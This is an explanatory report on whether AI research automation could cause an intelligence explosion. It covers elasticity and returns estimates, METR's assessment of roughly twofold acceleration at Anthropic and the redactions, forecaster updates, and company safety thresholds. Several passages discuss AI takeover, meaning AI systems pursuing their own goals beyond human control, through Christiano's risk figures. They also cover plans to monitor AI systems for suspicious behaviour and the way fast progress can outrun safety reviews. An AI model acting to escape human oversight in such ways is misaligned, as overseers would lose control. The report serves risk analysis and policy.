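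Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace labour with computing power should buy much more of it per employee. Using this relationship, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that companies would use six times as much computing power per employee if wages doubled relative to its price. At that value, computing power would not be an obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

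Whitfill and Wu also considered that experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. If an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, researchers have to test it at some fixed fraction of full size, so the tests become ten times larger when full-size training runs do. After accounting for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

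The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a near-full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power over the same period. If a calculation is the right unit, that share grew as computing power got cheaper, as it would if computing power could replace labour. If an experiment is the right unit, the share grew as computing power got more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't do without it.

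The data can't show which unit is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The ratio of research to training computing is also very uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

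Even a σ of 1, which lies between the two estimates, would probably prevent an explosion. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, r must then be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up roughly one third of model development costs. If labour's share of research effort is the same, Ho and Whitfill's range for r falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Their estimates therefore support an explosion only if labour can replace experiments fairly easily. A company could test whether it can by giving research teams different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

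### Efficiency and capability

In October 2026, Tadepalli published estimates for the model in which progress keeps accelerating only if the returns for efficiency and capability are both above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli compares the yearly fall in the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, about 2.5-fold, with the yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of their logarithms, 1.07.

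Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks from the time people needed for 96 of METR's test tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. The resulting return is 3.45.

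The central estimates of both returns are above 1, but the 95% intervals are wide: 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen. The finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations is more robust.

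The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Prices for running open models at a fixed score on a science test suggest that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for better hardware. Another study excludes the gains that depend on larger training runs and finds an improvement of only about 9% a year. Used alone, the first figure would give an efficiency return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth.

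The capability estimate depends on test tasks that may be easier for AI than real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which matters because Tadepalli's result depends only on how fast the horizon grows. Even so, with the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall to 1 only if the horizon took as long as 15 months to double.

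A more serious omission is computing power for experiments, since the model includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If researchers can't easily substitute for experiments (a low σ), that could stop an explosion even if both returns were above 1. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person, because it counts that judgement only as greater efficiency.

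### Data, difficult tasks and long training runs

Training also needs data. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers work around this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

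Progress could accelerate in some fields and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster without a similar acceleration in medicine or management. Safety planners could then face AI that is far better than people at finding software vulnerabilities but only slightly better at most other work.

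Tasks that AI can't do may also end an acceleration early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both start out using equal computing power, reducing that one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic already gets 50% of what the chips can deliver, programmers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the next bottleneck.

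The evidence that AI could get past these bottlenecks is mostly theoretical. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough can cause explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks those will be, or how much they will slow everything else.

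Training runs currently take three months or more. Chan and colleagues calculate that the software doubling that brings progress to ten times today's pace would take only about two weeks. If training still took three months, software would double about six times during a single run, so each new model would have to use a 64-fold improvement at once. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly upgrading an existing model, or by shortening the runs with more efficient algorithms, as Forethought suggests. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either method could go. On Ord's analysis, long training runs rule out infinite growth, but they could also make the jump from one model to the next larger, leaving the people who check the models fewer intermediate versions to study.

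### The sceptics' case

Sceptics usually start from diminishing returns. In fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that designing intelligent machines may be like chess, where each increase in computing power improves play by less. If the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

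That is a fair demand, but pointing to diminishing returns isn't enough to meet it, because r already accounts for them. Estimates of r for actual fields range from about 0.83 for computer chess, which fits the sceptics' argument, to about 1.9 for language models, which doesn't. Language models are much closer to the systems in question, but the chess data are better.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the current feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace, so better AI may keep progress steady instead of speeding it up. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

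Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam cites, also find that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but they estimate a much smaller shortfall. They measure capability in units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would sustain itself if each additional unit made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain per unit has been about 9%, so the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, though they also find that it has been strengthening. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), call these figures "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Estimates of the shortfall range from 1.7-fold to 10-fold, so we can be fairly confident that progress wasn't sustaining itself when they wrote, but we can't be confident about how soon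 it might.

These results are compatible with an r above 1 because they describe companies where people still do much of the research, whereas r describes what would happen once AI did all of it. The feedback loop could be weak today and become strong later if automation continues. Its weakness today does count against forecasts in which the acceleration has already begun. Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks AI is helping to improve AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

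Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. It questions whether highly capable AI would then produce technologies such as molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. That depends on how hard these technologies are to develop, which almost nobody has tried to work out. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology and estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given abilities would need to develop it. The only public example it found is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system, which could double in size in weeks if robot labour were plentiful. The speed of AI research alone is therefore not enough to predict how quickly the physical world would change.

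### How far the past can be a guide

All the estimates of r come from research run by people. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while full automation could add millions of researchers in a short time. Economists have tested the underlying equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. Ho and Whitfill's estimates could therefore be right about the past and still be a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers rose so suddenly.

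The data also cover a limited range of software progress. One study that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or nearly four OOMs. The fastest version of the tenfold calculation requires another 2.6 OOMs, which is a moderate extrapolation. Forethought estimates about twelve OOMs of software headroom, so assuming that r stays above 1 up to that ceiling means extrapolating three times as far as the data extend.

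The usual method also wouldn't reveal an approaching ceiling, because it divides one average growth rate by another. A steady r of 1.4 and an r that fell from 2 to 0.8 over the same period could produce the same estimate, although the first would suggest that progress might keep accelerating and the second that it was about to fade. To distinguish the two, researchers would need reliable yearly measurements of efficiency and research effort. Even then, a steady r would show only that any slowdown hadn't started yet.

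## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

By 2026 AI was doing a good part of the research at the leading AI companies, so an outsider with enough access could check whether progress had sped up. METR got that access at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI.

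### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

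The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR could include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from when most employees got access to it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with these models included, scores kept rising quickly after the jump that came with Claude Mythos. This makes it hard to believe that the trend was unchanged apart from that one jump, as someone who saw only the public models could argue. The unreleased models also raise the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

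The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. An index of this kind also has no natural unit, so whether a five-point gain near the top is as large as one near the bottom depends on how difficult the analyst assumes the tasks are. Under other analysis choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

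The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. The newest models score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer questions for measuring further gains.

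METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about 2x, though METR says the true figure could be nearer 1.3x or 3x. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. Nobody knows how much of the gain carries over to open-ended work, such as deciding which research to do next.

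METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal when progress first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher whom Brinsa cites said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

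AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR was therefore measuring people who work with AI, so its result doesn't give us r, which describes progress after AI has taken over all the research.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason is that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

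A reader can check some of the reasoning about the index, but can't check why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Nor can a reader check why METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, a finding that Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The second gap is more serious, because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the best reasons to doubt that acceleration would continue.

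Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not have settled either question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. METR kept control of its conclusions and was free to say where a redaction mattered. Even so, accepting the 80% figure means relying on METR's judgement, and METR describes the figure as a guess.

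Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. METR disclosed a conflict of interest involving a team member who received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

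If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speed-up at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates software from hardware, because better research speeds up only the algorithmic part of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is 0.57 plus 0.48 orders of magnitude, or 1.05 a year. If that total doubles to 2.10 and computation still contributes 0.57, algorithms have to contribute 1.53, which is 3.2 times as much as before. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

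This step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which METR's evidence supports. It also assumes that each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. The second assumption is much less certain, as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows.

To estimate how much labour a given acceleration in software progress requires, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments grows only as it did before, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

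The square comes from setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, to 1. With equal weights, a 2.5-fold acceleration in software takes 6.25 times as much labour if σ is 1 and about 4.7 times as much if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour is enough, because adding labour can at most double the speed. So if METR is right about the size of the acceleration and its cause, a σ as low as 0.5 looks unlikely.

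The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may have reached about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She describes it as a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people on larger teams each get less done.

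Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelvefold. It comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and mentioned its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The similarity between the tenfold and twelvefold figures may be a coincidence, since someone who codes an experiment twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

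A more damaging objection comes from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for only 55% of the resulting acceleration. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the total to AI and 36% to computing power for experiments.

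The same assumption undermines Cotra's second step. If experiments grew in proportion to labour, two to three times the progress would require only two to three times as much labour and as many experiments, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. METR's confident statement about training computation doesn't rule out this growth in experiments, because a company can run many more experiments without its main training runs growing any faster.

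Whether Tadepalli is right depends on how cheaply Anthropic could get the extra chips. It would have had to buy them or divert them from training and paying customers, and if that was expensive, labour accounted for more of the increase. Arguably, AI caused the whole increase, since the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made researchers faster. But the split between labour and experiments matters for regulation, because if experiments contributed as much as Tadepalli claims, a limit on computing power for research would slow the acceleration considerably. Tadepalli favours such limits for this reason.

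### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026, a month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind released *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report for its new model of the same name. The report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, but also that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved.

In a rather different account, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

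The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. The self-improvement Faisal describes includes AI helping researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, which is the partial automation in the October report. Such help can also be a major factor without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Four releases in five weeks are poor evidence of a faster pace, since the models belong to one generation and differ in how they trade speed against depth. Still, Kavukcuoglu gave his interview after several more weeks of work, and the lab may have learned something in that time.

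Google DeepMind's October finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI than Google DeepMind did, or used AI better. But each result also compares a company with its own past. Suppose two companies' models both now gain 18 points a year on a capability index. If one used to gain 9 and the other 13, the first has accelerated twofold and the second only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's slow period before late 2025 could explain part of the difference in this way.

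Measurements from outside the companies don't help much. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on a public index, 23 more than Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class, released more than seven months earlier. This looks like a leap, but Google's own report on the model finds no significant acceleration. At Anthropic, by contrast, the unreleased models strengthened the evidence for an acceleration. To find out whether the companies really differ, an evaluator would have to run the same tests on both companies' internal models over the same period.

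The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, after people found a new training method, and AI doing research had little to do with it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and turned to reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

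METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that change. If Anthropic's models followed the public trend, the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. It could be the start of a feedback loop, or it could come from a second useful method whose effects will also level off. A short run of benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, so the withheld evidence about causes is important.

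### How forecasters reacted

AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The group had last run its model less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version, which uses member Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

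Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now expect one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They name METR's assessment as the largest single reason for the change, and they tried several ways of estimating the new date:

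| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
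| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are far from independent. All of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and some use the same staff reports that METR considers weak. The February 2027 date is also weak because it comes from simulated histories to which the model had assigned a very low probability. When an event the model rated so unlikely happens, the model may be wrong in a way that also affects those histories. The date moves later if Lifland and colleagues also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. They looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

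Mowshowitz was less surprised. He notes that Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier, and thinks anyone who changed their forecast a lot in November had been ignoring what the companies were already saying. But Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers METR's result strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires progress to keep accelerating after that point with a fixed amount of computing power.

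Davidson considers each part of the feedback loop in turn. A moderate rise in capability produced a large rise in research labour, so that part of the loop is much stronger than he had thought. The extra labour then sped up progress without an equal increase in computing power, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Two weeks afterwards, Tadepalli objected that Anthropic may have increased its computing power for experiments too, which weakens even this conclusion. In the last part of the loop, research produces better AI, and Davidson thinks the returns are slightly higher than he had believed. He adds that sceptics of AI's role need another explanation for the faster progress, and that the obvious one is that research itself yields more than expected, which would also strengthen the loop.

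Davidson concludes that whether progress keeps accelerating "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he thinks people are not ready for that.

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) recounts lectures given in Toronto in November by Paul Christiano, whose earlier case for gradual takeoff Scott Alexander had explained. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. He described a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

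He was more specific about the coming year in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, and says the risk of takeover in that period is closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because otherwise a thief could use a company's methods to race ahead if the company later slowed down for safety. He thinks putting that protection in place would take at least some months and possibly a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

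According to Constantin, Christiano changed his view partly because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. Both are impressive, but they come from work with a clear test of success, and a system that takes over from people would also have to be good at work without one. Christiano's probabilities are personal judgements, not derived from a model, but they are worth taking seriously because he has spent years on the subject and had argued for a gradual takeoff.

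### Speed without distance

Every measurement here is of a rate, and none shows how far the systems are from any ceiling. METR compares two slopes, Google DeepMind considers whether its research has sped up, and the staff polls collect estimates of how much faster people work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Only the first has a known maximum, 100%. Reaching it would mark the beginning of takeoff, as METR defines the term, but wouldn't show how far takeoff could go.

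We also can't infer the ceiling from the speed. In the growth model with a gradual slowdown, lowering the ceiling from twelve OOMs to four delayed the first OOM by only about 9%. The top of METR's interval is nearly twice the bottom, so its data fit both ceilings equally well and would fit many others.

METR's finding about bottlenecks comes closest to being evidence about headroom. If effective compute was growing by about one OOM a year and the pace has doubled, a year without obstacles implies room for roughly two more OOMs. Forethought estimates room for about twelve from software alone. Inspecting one company's next twelve months can't show whether the other ten exist. Yearly figures on efficiency and research effort could show whether returns were falling. Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress might contain some of those figures, but the company withheld the estimates.

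## Company thresholds and policy proposals: when oversight must be ready

AI companies have to plan their safeguards without knowing how intelligent AI can ultimately become. The leading ones publish safety frameworks, which list capability thresholds and the stronger safeguards the company intends to have once its AI crosses them. These documents are evidence of whether planners treat takeoff speed as the deciding factor.

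### Thresholds of speed and thresholds of capability

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two apply to AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. A third applies to AI that people rely on so heavily, and that has access to so many sensitive systems, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. These three depend on what AI can do and how people use it. Only the fourth, for automated research, includes a test of the pace of progress.

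Anthropic's AI can cross the research threshold by reaching a level of capability or through "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To reach the capability level, it must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration counts as dramatic only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to make progress accelerate further.

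Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

The wording has changed twice since February. The February version was unclear about whether AI had to double the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace, which is a much harder threshold to reach. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up software progress only about 1.4-fold.

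Under Anthropic's July revision, a company would not cross the threshold if its AI greatly sped up research while ideas became harder to find, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic's reason was that the two effects might continue to cancel out. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, but it means that AI could do most of a company's research without crossing it. People would then have to rely on the thresholds for sabotage and full replacement of staff. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to alter a threshold when they cross it in a way that seems harmless.

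OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also used both speed and capability to set thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "critical" threshold for self-improvement. AI would cross it by outperforming human research scientists, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI planned to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one threshold for AI that had accelerated AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that could do, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so OpenAI and Google DeepMind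 may have changed theirs since.

None of these thresholds refers to a ceiling. This is some evidence that planners care more about speed and current capability, but a simpler explanation is that a company needs thresholds it can at least estimate, and nobody can measure the distance to a ceiling. Anthropic's speed test also depends implicitly on how far AI is from a ceiling. If AI were about to reach one, continuing the trend wouldn't make progress accelerate further, so a doubled pace would not meet the test.

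Crossing the research threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. It also plans to test its models for misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings, and to publish its findings with an outside review.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Every leading developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could steal its models and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic promises to delay its own work until it can make such an argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If every relevant competitor already has strong safety measures, it promises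 to match them, delaying its work if necessary. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

### How the threshold worked in practice

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and rates the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, however, that Anthropic had become less sure of this because its models had reached the top of its best research tests. Those tests were no longer informative, so the assessment depended more on estimates of speed.

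In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but one still below twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

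In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it. By November, Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

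Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was therefore a matter of judgement, which the policy leaves to Anthropic. The company must arrange a full outside review if it concludes that its models have crossed the threshold and its public report omits information that readers need to assess the risk. Otherwise it has to arrange one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, asks for it. A company can therefore avoid the automatic review by judging itself to be just below the threshold. The rule did no harm in this case, because Anthropic let METR examine the August report anyway, but a developer less interested in outside scrutiny could exploit it.

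The earlier report had received a less favorable review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low in February. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Anthropic then changed its position over 15 days in the documents for its stock-market listing. In the first filing, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

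Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the speed test allows a company to act on what it expects. This makes sense because the research behind new models is already finished by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, so a company that waits for the scores will always act late.

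The drawback is that outsiders can check even less. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. It has said it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

### Three months between test and verdict

Suppose a safety review takes three months from the first test to the verdict. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI improves during the review by as much as it used to in six months. If progress speeds up tenfold, it improves by as much as it used to in thirty months, so the reviewed system is two and a half years out of date by the old standard when the verdict arrives. If effective compute used to grow by one order of magnitude a year, the newest systems in the tenfold case would be 2.5 orders of magnitude beyond the one under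 review.

METR's review of the August report took longer than this. It came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covers. The table compares that delay with some shorter ones.

| Time from test to verdict | Months of old-style progress at the old rate | At twice the rate | At ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 days (METR's review) | 3.7 | 7.4 | 37 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 30 |
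| 30 days | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 days | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |

If METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is right, Anthropic's models improved by more than seven months' worth of progress at the old rate while METR was assessing the July models. If progress were ten times as fast as the old rate, a reviewer would have to finish in nine days to limit the improvement during the review to three months' worth.

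A company can lessen this problem by scheduling tests according to progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. At ten orders of magnitude a year it takes 22 days, so tests would become more frequent as progress sped up. The July 2026 policy instead requires a report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. At the faster rate, effective compute would grow more than fourfold in those 30 days.

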